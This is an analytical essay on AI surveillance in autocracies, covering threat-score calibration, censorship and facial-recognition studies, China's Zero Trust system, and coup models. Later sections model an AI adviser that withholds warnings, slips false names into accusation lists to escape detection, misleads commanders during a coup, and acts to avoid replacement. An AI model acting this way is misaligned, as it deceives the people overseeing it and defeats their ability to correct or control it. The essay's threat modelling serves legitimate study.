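
A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more loyal people (false positives), and punishing them causes resentment. A high threshold spares more loyal people but misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that improving the software cannot remove this trade-off.

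In one example, a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it is 99% accurate, it will probably catch at least nine of them, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. Police who pursue every alarm waste time and anger the public, but if they ignore the alarms, the government has paid for a system it does not use.

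False alarms are a much smaller problem for a ruler who watches only his elite. Suppose that 2 of his 100 senior officers are plotting. A system with the same 99% accuracy would flag about three officers, two of them plotters. That accuracy is probably too optimistic, because senior officers know how surveillance works and have the means to avoid it. The table therefore assumes a less accurate system and uses invented figures to show what happens at three thresholds.

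| Threshold | Share of plotters caught | Share of loyal officers flagged | Officers flagged | Accusations that are right | Chance that at least one plotter escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 2.0 | 51% | 75% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 6.7 | 27% | 19% |
| Low | 98% | 20% | 21.6 | 9% | 4% |

At the middle threshold, the system flags about 6.7 officers on average, of whom 1.8, or about 27%, are plotters. The ruler can make the flags more reliable by raising the threshold, but he will then probably miss a plotter, and one may be enough for a coup. If he lowers the threshold until the system misses hardly any plotters, he has to suspect a fifth of his high command.

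Even so, seven names are few enough for people to investigate. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 1.6 plotters and 0.2 loyal officers on the list, and 87% of the remaining accusations would be right. A real second check would probably do worse. Investigators who read the same intercepted messages will tend to make the same mistakes, and interrogators who expect a confession can get one from an innocent officer.

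Anastasopoulos and Lian write about citizens and do not discuss coups. They accept that AI can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects, but think it far less reliable at sifting millions of people for unknown opponents. A ruler's generals fall somewhere between these cases. He knows who they are and has files on all of them, but wants to know what they intend. An operator can check a face match against a photograph, but has nothing similar for checking a prediction of betrayal until the coup begins.

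Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That arithmetic depends on the error rate. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would raise about ten false alarms in the population of a million, and half of its alarms would be right. The trade-off would still exist, but a ruler could easily tolerate it.

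Whether errors can fall that far depends partly on how much data the software can learn from. Svolik's worldwide count includes only 205 successful coups, and many plotters had no mobile phone to monitor. No dictator can train software on hundreds of plots by his own generals. A large language model may not need such examples, since it can read an officer's messages and reason about them as a human analyst would. But the ruler would still have to find out how often the officers it flagged were really plotting, and he has very few known plots to test it on.

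### Errors that start with the regime

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) worry more about what AI learns from an autocracy than about how often it errs. A machine-learning system adapts to feedback, and in an autocracy fear and censorship shape much of that feedback. They warn that AI can undermine such regimes "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). The software may make the country appear to agree with its leaders and hide its divisions until it is too late to deal with them.

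Such an error could affect the elite. Suppose a security service distrusts officers who trained abroad. Of its 1,000 officers, 200 trained abroad, and 10% of each group have taken bribes. The service investigates half of the foreign-trained officers and finds 10 offenders. It investigates only 5% of the other 800 and finds 4. Its records show offences by one in 20 foreign-trained officers and one in 200 of the others. Software that learns from these records will rate foreign-trained officers as ten times as likely to be corrupt, although both groups take bribes at the same rate. If the service then uses the software to decide whom to investigate next, the new records will seem to confirm its prejudice.

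*Spirals of Delusion* was a magazine essay and did not test its arguments. One of its three writers admitted in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) that these boldly stated arguments were better described as "plausibility claims". He recommended the work of Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, who had independently made a similar argument and tested it with data.

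Yang's paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), describes a trade-off between repression and information. People who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so their posts contain less of what an AI needs to recognise dissent. Yang found that censorship AI was less accurate where there had been more repression, and even less accurate in a crisis, when people say things they had kept to themselves. The software would therefore be least reliable when a dictator most needed it, and Yang found that simply collecting more data did not easily fix the problem.

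Material from freer countries did help. Yang and a co-author later warned in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies provide valuable information for repressive AI. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Law (2026) thinks this help is limited, because Chinese users write in puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. He therefore advises Chinese people on those platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot collect examples of the code. Law is also trying to encourage dissidents, and his conclusion that human ingenuity can still outpace AI censorship is partly a hope.

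A regime can also get better information by easing repression. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, China's censors have left much criticism of the government online and concentrated on posts that might lead to collective action. This let the central government see what people were angry about while making it hard for them to organise. The same overview warns that if a government censors too much, it can come to depend on its regional officials or security services for information, and they can use that dependence to pursue their own aims.

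This remedy seems hard to apply to generals. A ruler can let villagers complain about a mayor, but a general who complained about the ruler would take a serious risk even if invited to speak. An officer who praises the ruler sincerely and one who is waiting for a chance to overthrow him may therefore leave the same written record. Yang's findings are about censoring the public, but the problem he describes could be worse among the elite, because their words are weaker evidence of what they think.

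### Facial recognition and protest

Some of the best evidence that AI helps an autocracy concerns cameras, which record a person's face whether or not he is hiding his opinions. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinese police used facial recognition. They gathered 9,267 reported protests, public demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province had ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

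Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had unrest one standard deviation above its usual level, its purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it and had not anticipated it.

Police buy the most facial recognition where they expect trouble, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. Weather affects whether people go out to protest, and the police can't control it. The researchers predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have from its local weather and from whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. They then checked whether weather that favoured protest had less effect where the police already owned more facial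 recognition.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of the technology reduced the effect of such weather on protests by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect in half, but cameras alone made no difference. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect. This counts against the explanation that well-run places buy more software and also have fewer protests.

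In the simplest version of the test, the result is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one this strong up to one time in ten. With a control for population, it reaches the usual 5% level. Although police had no control over the weather, they chose how much technology to buy, so something else about the places that bought most might explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

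They also found that, a year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people and assigned more of the new recruits to desks instead of patrols. This suggests that facial recognition saved labour on the street but still needed people to interpret its output.

Facial recognition therefore seems to reduce local unrest, but anger that spreads across a whole country is harder to contain. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022 China was controlling movement with a phone-based health code that turned green, yellow or red. People whose code wrongly turned red could be quarantined with no workable appeal. When a banking scandal in Henan province threatened to bring depositors onto the streets, local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling. In November, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the authorities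 no forbidden words to suppress. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while the police kept detaining some protesters.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". The health code is an imperfect example, because its errors came from crude rules and abuse by officials as well as from faulty prediction. Protesters were also angry about the lockdowns themselves, which would have been unpopular even with a perfectly accurate code.

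Iran relied more on cameras. After the protests of 2022, it installed AI-driven street cameras to find women breaking the dress code, but many kept defying it. In January 2026, millions protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have passed 30,000. The cameras could identify protesters but could not disperse them, so the rulers still depended on armed men willing to shoot. If those men had refused, as Romania's soldiers did in 1989, the cameras would not have saved the regime.

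### Officials who switched off the system

Protests show little about how well AI can watch an elite. China's anti-corruption campaign is better evidence, because the state has used software on its own officials. Chen described one such system in a 2019 *South China Morning Post* article, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the system, which its researchers called Zero Trust, with the Communist Party's internal control bodies.

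Zero Trust could search more than 150 protected government databases and map an official's relatives and friends. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a public contract in the name of someone close to him. It then calculated the probability that he was corrupt and alerted the authorities if it exceeded a set level. Its operators therefore faced the calibration dilemma. To train the system, discipline officials had spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns in old records.

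The system relied less than Yang's censorship software on what people said, and it could compare sources that a single official could not easily falsify. If a village reported spending money on a road, the system could look for the road in satellite images. According to the researchers, it had caught 8,721 government employees since 2012 for embezzlement, nepotism and other misconduct. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

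Even so, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county in Hunan province had shut the system down. One researcher suggested that the local governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". A discipline official in Ningxiang, one of the few places still using it, said he was under enormous pressure. An official in Xiushui county told Chen that nobody had been willing to hand over the data, though people usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Some officials also questioned whether the system could legally read sensitive databases, since no law or regulation authorised a computer to do so.

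The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area, mostly poor places far from the centres of power. One researcher said its designers wanted to avoid provoking large-scale resistance among officials, especially the most powerful. The trial therefore left out the people most able to threaten a ruler.

Zero Trust does not show that AI sees poorly, although sceptics can cite it. A researcher said the system was right in most cases, but admitted that it was poor at explaining its conclusions and needed a person to work closely with it. It seems to have failed politically because it worked well enough to frighten the officials who could turn it off. This fits the earlier suggestion that ministers with real power would refuse to let a ruler install such a system. However, the story depends heavily on researchers with an interest in praising their own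 work, and the local governments did not respond to Chen's questions. The article gives no figure for how many honest officials the system flagged.

The effort continued after the setback. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* describes how investigators in the city of Suihua used the Chinese language model DeepSeek to examine old-age subsidies in March 2025. They found payments to three dead people, which led them to a wider network of corruption. In another case, DeepSeek took 72 hours to trace bribes through 20 shell companies, which would have taken investigators three months by hand. Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that the authorities detained Feng Jiang, who managed state assets in Zhejiang province, in January 2025 after AI flagged signs of misconduct in public tenders. A court later sent him to prison for two and a half years.

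China's government now wants to extend this approach. Reuters reports that eight agencies have told public bodies to use AI to look for collusion in bids and to supervise the committees that judge them. The party's top discipline body also promoted digital supervision at its plenary session in January 2026, according to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang Zekun, *China Daily*, 2026). Officials have evidently not managed to keep AI out of anti-corruption work altogether.

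These cases involve fraud, which investigators can confirm by tracing payments and contracts. Two generals may conspire just by talking in private, which leaves no such records. The targets were also mostly minor figures. Xi Jinping's campaign has brought down two former defence ministers and reached the force that controls China's nuclear missiles, but RSIS does not claim that AI found any of these men.

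Corruption files could still help the ruler remove a plotter, or anyone else he wanted gone. Where many officials have taken bribes, an AI that found them all would give him a legal reason to dismiss almost anyone without proving disloyalty, even if it could not predict coups. But he would still have to decide for himself which of the guilty to spare.

### Language models and the people who check them

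Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from older technology. Beraja and colleagues' data end in 2020, Zero Trust was in use before 2019, and Yang's first results date from 2023. Censors in those years often used lists of forbidden words, which people could evade with a pun. A language model can process the meaning of a sentence and might recognise a joke it had never seen.

In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset for training a language model to find sensitive posts. Xiao Qiang, a censorship researcher at Berkeley, called it clear evidence that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use such models to improve repression. He expected a model trained this way to be much more efficient and precise than keyword filters and human reviewers. The dataset shows what its makers wanted to do, but not how well the resulting model worked.

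Some of China's censorship is already fast and intrusive. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law recounts that a user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about immortality, which disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. A private joke between two people is much closer to elite conversation than a street protest is. But the censors already knew what subject to look for, and they might not anticipate the words a plotter would choose.

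Law also describes leaked documents about surveillance and censorship technology that China exports. The AI scans network traffic and flags suspicious users, and human analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do. Chinese platforms similarly leave ambiguous posts to human censors. Sceptics can argue that governments would not pay for these analysts and censors if the software could be trusted alone. The inference is reasonable, though a government might also keep people involved because it does not want software to make political decisions.

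Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that human review creates its own dilemma. If the system acts without it, a small error rate can produce thousands of wrongful punishments, but if people have to approve each alarm, alerts pile up and the state loses the speed that made AI attractive. A language model could relieve this bottleneck by summarizing the evidence behind each alarm for the analyst, who would then be relying on the AI's summary to judge the AI's accusation.

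A rule that people must review the alarms also doesn't ensure that they do so carefully. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six state systems and identifies weak compliance by users as something that can nullify human oversight. One of the six is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which China uses in Xinjiang. It combines cameras, wireless data and police checkpoints to flag people as risky before they have done anything, according to *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* by Barez, Friend and colleagues. If an official approves every alarm without reading the file, the software has more power than its accuracy justifies.

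### A ruler who acts on bad accusations

AI's accusations can affect what a ruler does even if, as the sceptics show, they often name the wrong people. In the earlier example of the accused minister, a strike was justified if the chance of guilt was at least about 5%, or a third if ministers were hard to replace. At the middle threshold in the table, 27% of accusations are right. A ruler who could easily replace his officers would therefore remove all seven on the list, about five of them loyal, while a ruler who could not would wait for better evidence.

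Inaccurate accusations can also deter plotters. An officer considering a coup cares how much plotting raises his chance of being flagged, not what share of the accusations is right. At the middle threshold, plotting raises that chance from 5% to 90%. In the earlier example, a guard with a wage of 60 valued loyalty at 57 and a coup at 54. If the ruler removes everyone the system flags before a plotter can act, loyalty is worth about 54 to the guard and a coup about 5. The system makes him much less likely to rebel, even though nearly three in four of its accusations are false.

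That result requires the software to be much better than chance at recognising plotters, and nobody has shown this for an elite. If it flagged loyal and disloyal officers equally often, it would frighten them all without giving them a reason to be loyal. Officers might still believe that the software works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the public's exaggerated fear of such systems the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Public failures weaken the bluff, and generals who had seen several loyal colleagues arrested might stop believing in it fairly soon.

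False accusations also accumulate. If the ruler repeats the screening every year and each year's errors are independent, a loyal officer has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once in ten years. An officer who expects this has less reason to stay loyal, as do guards who know that machines will replace them. An officer who learns he is on the list has almost nothing to lose by attempting a coup. A ruler who acts on unreliable accusations may provoke the plots he fears, especially if the list leaks before he can arrest the people on it.

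So even an AI that sees poorly can affect who keeps power if the ruler acts on its reports. In the Chinese systems, people hold most of that influence, because analysts set the sensitivity and discipline officials decide what to do with the results. A ruler who found them too slow or distrusted them might let a sheltered AI set its own threshold. With the figures in the table, the AI could then flag two officers or 22 without inventing an accusation, and the ruler would have no obvious way to tell which number was right.

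## Can a watcher without troops decide who rules?

An AI that sets its own threshold for suspicion can influence which generals lose their posts, but it commands none of their soldiers. Harari thinks whoever controls an autocrat's information controls the state, while the sceptics think armed men still decide who governs. Rulers have long employed viziers, secretaries and spymasters who knew a lot but commanded few or no troops. Political scientists have modelled how such people betray a ruler, and how someone without an army might determine whether a coup succeeds.

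### The adviser who can tell which plots will succeed

According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) was the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, when an enemy tries to overthrow the ruler, the ruler's chief adviser, the vizier, must choose between defending the ruler and helping the enemy. He wants to be on the winning side, so he prefers to expose a weak enemy and join a strong one. A competent vizier is better at telling weak enemies from strong ones.

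A simplified example, not Egorov and Sonin's own, shows why this makes him dangerous. Suppose half the plotters are strong and half are weak. If the vizier keeps silent, a strong plotter succeeds nine times in ten and a weak one once in ten. If he reports the plot, the ruler always survives and pays him 40. If he keeps silent, he gets 70 when the plot succeeds, but when it fails he is executed, which counts as 0.

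A vizier who cannot tell strong plotters from weak ones expects 0.5 × 70 = 35 from staying silent, which is less than he gets from reporting, so he reports every plot. A vizier who can always tell them apart expects 0.9 × 70 = 63 from staying silent about a strong plotter and only 7 from staying silent about a weak one. He therefore reports the weak plots and lets the strong ones go ahead, and the ruler falls in 45% of all plots. A vizier gains by staying silent about plotters he thinks are strong once he is right about a plotter more than about 59% of the time.

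The ruler could offer more than 63 for a report. But Egorov and Sonin point out that a reward depends on the ruler's willingness to pay it later, and a punishment depends on his still being in power. They conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, often prefer a mediocre adviser who will stay loyal. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the threat to the ruler but raises the stakes for him, so he values loyalty even more and makes worse decisions.

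In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called their original work a "toy model" and warned that such models are often impractical for precise forecasts. The model also conflicts with McMahon and Slantchev's claim that rulers hire the ablest general and control him by limiting his resources. That method works better on a general than on a vizier, whose power comes only from what he knows, because a ruler who restricts an adviser's information loses the advice he is paying for.

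The same is true of an AI. A ruler installs one because it can identify plotters better than his officials can, so a mediocre system would defeat the purpose. If the AI reads the messages of both the plotters and the palace guard, it may be able to estimate a plot's chances better than the plotters can.

Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him through a coup. An AI without weapons could not do that, but it could choose which plots to report.

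### An AI that the next ruler would keep

The AI's incentive to stay silent depends on what would happen to it after the ruler fell. In the earlier example of a strong outside threat, loyalty was worth 24 to a guard, and standing aside was worth 32 if he had a 0.8 chance of surviving the change of regime. An AI might have better prospects, since a new ruler would inherit a system that already held information on the elite. Suppose there is a 0.95 probability that he would keep it running on the same terms, worth 40. Standing aside is then worth 0.95 × 40 = 38 to the AI, compared with 24 for loyalty.

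Even under the weak threat, where loyalty yielded 38, the AI would lose nothing by staying silent. To make loyalty the better choice under the strong threat, the ruler would have to improve the AI's terms from 40 to more than 63. He could improve a general's terms by raising his salary, but he may not know what an AI would consider an improvement.

These figures assume that the AI values being kept running and that the successor wants to keep it. If the AI does not value this, 38 is no better than 24. Officers whose messages an AI has read for years might prefer to destroy it, just as officials in parts of Hunan shut down the anti-corruption system Zero Trust. If the AI's chance of surviving the change were only 0.5, standing aside would be worth 20 and loyalty would be better. A successor who realised that the AI had let his predecessor fall would also have good reason to get rid of it.

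### Taking influence instead of bribes

A watcher can also gain power while the ruler stays in office. *Preventive Repression*, by Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski, models security agents whose job is to stop opponents from organising. The agents face two temptations, which Dragu and Przeworski call politics and corruption. Politics is using their position to gain influence at the ruler's expense, while corruption is enriching themselves in ways that do not directly harm the ruler, such as extorting money from businesses.

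In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive when his agents are tempted only by political influence than when they can choose between that and corruption, and both he and the agents are better off. Opportunities for corruption weaken the agents' incentive to prevent threats. This makes sense if influence over a ruler lasts only as long as he does, whereas a policeman who lives on bribes can often go on collecting them under the next government.

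An AI has no obvious use for bribes. Under the model, an AI that wanted influence might protect the ruler well while taking over more and more of his decisions, until he was a puppet. But this applies a theory built for human agents to an AI, which might have its own version of corruption. For example, it might use the state's chips for its own purposes and neglect surveillance.

In the loyalty example, by contrast, the AI lets the ruler fall. The difference depends on whether the AI could keep its influence under a new ruler. An AI whose power came from years of learning one man's fears would lose much of that power when he fell, while one whose power came from files on the whole elite would lose very little.

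### Joining the side that seems to be winning

Neither model explains how a ruler with loyal troops could fall to someone who has none. Naunihal Singh comes closer in *Seizing Power*, the source for Davidson's account of how soldiers pick the likely winner. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on what he expects them to do. He rejects the views that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election among officers.

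According to Australian Outlook, Singh calls the plotters' pretence that they have already won "making a fact". The pretence becomes true if enough officers believe it.

Singh drew on a dataset of 471 coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He studied seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 in detail, along with the failed Soviet coup of 1991. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh they had chosen sides out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with it. Singh also found that coups were more likely to succeed when higher-ranking officers led them, which he attributes to generals' greater ability to control what other officers hear.

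The Soviet case is the most relevant to an AI. In Singh's account, the men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than their opponent Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. Yeltsin's side spread the belief that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their own soldiers would obey and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

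Some of this evidence has other explanations. An officer who joined the winners would rather describe his choice as concern for his men than as opportunism. Generals also command more soldiers than captains, so their success also fits the view that coups are battles. Francesco Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that success rates mainly reflect how much risk plotters will accept, because they move only when their chances seem good enough. His model also treats coups as a coordination problem, and he writes that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often. But in that model a plotter's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to the ruler, and an AI that only watches would have only closeness to the ruler.

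Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too readily. He objects that seven of the eight detailed cases come from one country and that the dataset omits the coups of the 1920s and 1930s. In February 1936, for example, junior Japanese officers occupied much of central Tokyo and at first seemed to have the advantage over their opponents in the army. The emperor then ordered the army to put down the rebellion. Because the prevailing ideology held that he was divine, no one with influence could keep supporting the rebels.

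### Telling each commander what the others will do

An AI that advised a whole army could directly shape commanders' beliefs about whether a coup would succeed. Suppose a commander gets 40 if he stays loyal and the ruler survives, 60 if he joins a coup that succeeds, and nothing if he picks the losing side. He should join whenever he thinks the coup has more than a 40% chance of success. An AI that raised his estimate from 30% to 50% would lead him to join, even if his opinion of the ruler stayed the same.

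A small lie could also have a large effect. Imagine ten commanders, one of whom will rebel alone. The second will join once one other has moved, the third once two have, and so on. If they all receive accurate reports, all ten rebel. If the AI tells the third that only one commander has moved, he stays in barracks, and so do the seven who were waiting for larger numbers. The AI's report to a single commander could therefore decide whether the ruler survives.

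Plotters have traditionally used a radio station. An officer who hears a broadcast can assume that his colleagues have heard it too, while one who receives a private message has to wonder what they have been told. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning what everybody knows that everybody else knows. An AI would have the radio's advantage only if commanders knew that they were all consulting the same system and expected one another to believe it. The scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which officers hack the army's AI adviser, depends on this shared reliance.

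### A false name or a missing one

The ruler would find it hard to prove that an AI had betrayed him, because an honest system also makes mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 officers, an honest system set to the middle threshold missed one plotter in ten, and about 73% of its accusations were wrong.

Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 5% chance that his AI is disloyal, and then discovers it made a mistake. The table shows how suspicious he should become, assuming that a disloyal AI would always have made that mistake on purpose and that an honest AI's errors are independent.

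| What the ruler discovers | How often an honest AI makes this mistake | Chance that the AI is disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| An officer it accused was loyal | 73% of accusations | 7% |
| It did not report a plotter | 10% of plotters | 34% |
| It did not report two plotters in separate plots | 1% of such pairs | 84% |

A false accusation barely raises the ruler's suspicion that the AI is disloyal, because he expects most accusations to be false. The poor accuracy that sceptics point to therefore helps a disloyal AI. If an honest system accused the wrong person only 1% of the time, a single false accusation would raise his suspicion from 5% to 84%.

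Counting the accusations would not help much either. The honest system flags an average of about five loyal officers per screening, varying by about two. If the AI added one false name each year, the ruler would need about 19 yearly screenings to distinguish the increase from chance, and he would also have to learn the truth about everyone it accused. The AI could also replace one loyal officer on the list with another, leaving the total unchanged. He might notice only if the accused had something in common, such as having criticised the AI.

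Withholding a warning is riskier for the AI if the ruler survives to find out. He might learn of the plot from a talkative conspirator or a rival agency, and two such discoveries should almost convince him that the AI is withholding warnings. If the unreported plot succeeds, he cannot investigate, though his successor might be able to.

The AI must also avoid being caught forging a message. An honest system can misread a real message, but it would not invent one, so a minister who could prove he never sent the message in his file would give the ruler much better evidence against the AI than the table does. But he would need to reach the ruler before his arrest, and the ruler would need to have kept the original messages where the AI could not alter them.

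### How far people believe a persuasive AI

An AI would also have to convince the ruler or his commanders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a neutral chat on a non-political topic.

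AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by only 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after practising against it and seeing what it would have written in their place.

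In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

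Unlike a wary ruler, these participants were online volunteers with no reason to fear the person or system they were talking to. Nobody argued the other side during the conversation, whereas a ruler may have a defence minister and a brother who would. He has also known many of his ministers for decades, and his opinion of an old colleague may be harder to change than an opinion about a policy. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, but it did not disappear.

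Being suspicious of an AI only because it is a machine may protect the autocrat less than he expects. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Insisting on short written briefings might work better, since the AI lost its advantage when it had to be brief, though his AI would still choose what went into them.

The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a ruler who reads the AI's reports every morning gives it regular chances to renew its influence, and nobody in the experiments did that. Fading hardly matters for a commander on the night of a coup, because the AI's influence on him has to last only a few hours.

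A shift on a scale of agreement also differs from a decision to arrest someone. In the earlier example of the accused minister, a ruler whose ministers were hard to replace would act if he put the chance of guilt at a third or more. If he started at 25%, raising his estimate by ten percentage points would be enough. No experiment has tested whether an AI could do this to a frightened man with real power and other sources of advice.

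### What a watcher still needs from other people

Secret police chiefs had much of the information that such an AI would have, and many also had armed men, but this did not always save them. Thomson's *Watching the Watchers* recounts how Genrikh Yagoda, the head of Stalin's secret police, staged show trials of the dictator's rivals before Stalin replaced and executed him. Yagoda's successor, Nikolai Yezhov, led the agency through the Great Terror and then lost his post too, after Stalin claimed that Yezhov was planning to assassinate him. Yezhov's ambitious deputy, Lavrentii Beria, had been undermining him from inside the agency. Stalin could remove his watchers because others were willing to inform on them and carry out the arrests.

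Thomson calls violence "the ultimate arbiter of power in autocracies", so an unarmed AI trying to replace a ruler would need a partner who could use force. It could choose among generals who already had followers, perhaps by warning one of them that he was about to be arrested, but it could not install a man whom no soldier would obey. Once in power, the partner would command the troops, and the AI would depend on him for electricity.

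Other people also have their own sources of information. During the plot against Hitler in July 1944, Orbach writes, the conspirators' assurances that the whole army had joined them influenced many officers while Hitler's fate was uncertain. When the radio announced that he was alive, even the plot's supporters began to desert it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the public through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

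An AI that ran a country's censorship might cut off a call like Erdoğan's, which the Turkish plotters failed to do. It would still have trouble stopping a colonel from driving to the next barracks to ask what his colleagues planned to do. Its influence would be greatest in the first few hours, before officers could check what it had told them, and in regimes where officers were afraid to talk to each other.

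### If the AI also controls the weapons

Automated weapons would remove the AI's need for a partner with soldiers. They would also solve much of its coordination problem, because machines under a single system would act together. Human units would still have to decide whether to resist, but armed machines already in the streets would be a strong sign of who was going to win.

In the loyalty example, an unarmed watcher cannot carry out a coup by itself. If an armed AI had the same chances as the human guard, a coup would yield 54 under the weak threat, compared with 38 for either loyalty or standing aside. Under the strong threat, a coup would yield only 18, and the AI would still do best by standing aside. Arming the AI would therefore add most to the danger when the country was otherwise calm. This requires a stronger assumption than before, that the AI wants to rule, or wants something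 that ruling would bring, and not merely to keep running.

Much would depend on whether people could still refuse or interrupt the AI's orders. If soldiers had to approve every strike, the AI could choose the targets but would need their consent, though a soldier who relied on it to identify the target might approve a strike on a loyal unit. Crews who fuel, load and repair drones could ground them within days, but a coup may be over sooner. An AI that controlled only the doors and drones around a palace could seize the ruler before anyone else had time to act, as Niger's presidential guard did.

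## Would an AI use such a position for its own ends?

An AI that controlled a ruler's information, or the drones around his palace, could bring him down without wanting power. It might misread the evidence, follow its instructions in a way he never intended, or act to prevent its own replacement. It might also refuse to help him persecute people because its developer had trained it to refuse. The reason would determine what triggered the AI to act against him and how much warning he would get.

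### Four possible motives

An AI with no lasting aims handles each task separately, so its mistakes serve no larger plan. It may accuse a loyal general one day and miss a disloyal one the next. In early 2026 Anthropic took a similar view of its model Claude Opus 4.6, which it did not believe had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risk of sabotage. A ruler with such an AI gets bad advice, as the sceptics describe, but the AI is not a rival to him.

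An AI may instead pursue the goal it was given in ways the ruler did not want. Suppose its instructions are to keep the regime in power, and it estimates that the regime has a 70% chance of lasting another five years under the ageing ruler and an 85% chance under his defence minister. Following its instructions would mean helping the minister replace him. If its instructions are to keep the ruler himself in office, it might cut him off from everyone who could remove him, including the doctors who would declare him unfit.

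An AI that wants to keep running or gain influence has its own interests. The AI in the earlier example let the ruler fall because his successor would probably keep using it.

An AI may have learned values in training that conflict with repression. It could refuse an order, warn the victims or do the work badly. An AI that refused to draw up an arrest list could leave a ruler as exposed as Ceaușescu was in 1989, when Romania's soldiers stopped shooting protesters.

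| Motive | What would change the AI's behaviour | What the ruler would face |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting aim | Poor data and unfamiliar cases | Mistakes that follow no plan |
| An assigned goal taken too far | The way he words the goal and judges the results | Good service until the goal and his interests diverge |
| Staying in operation or gaining influence | A plan to replace it, or a chance to widen its role | A guard with interests of its own |
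| Values from training | The cruelty of the order | Refusals, leaks or poor work during a crackdown |

These motives can overlap. Even an AI that cares only about its task has a reason to avoid being replaced, and acting on that reason would look much like ambition to an outside observer.

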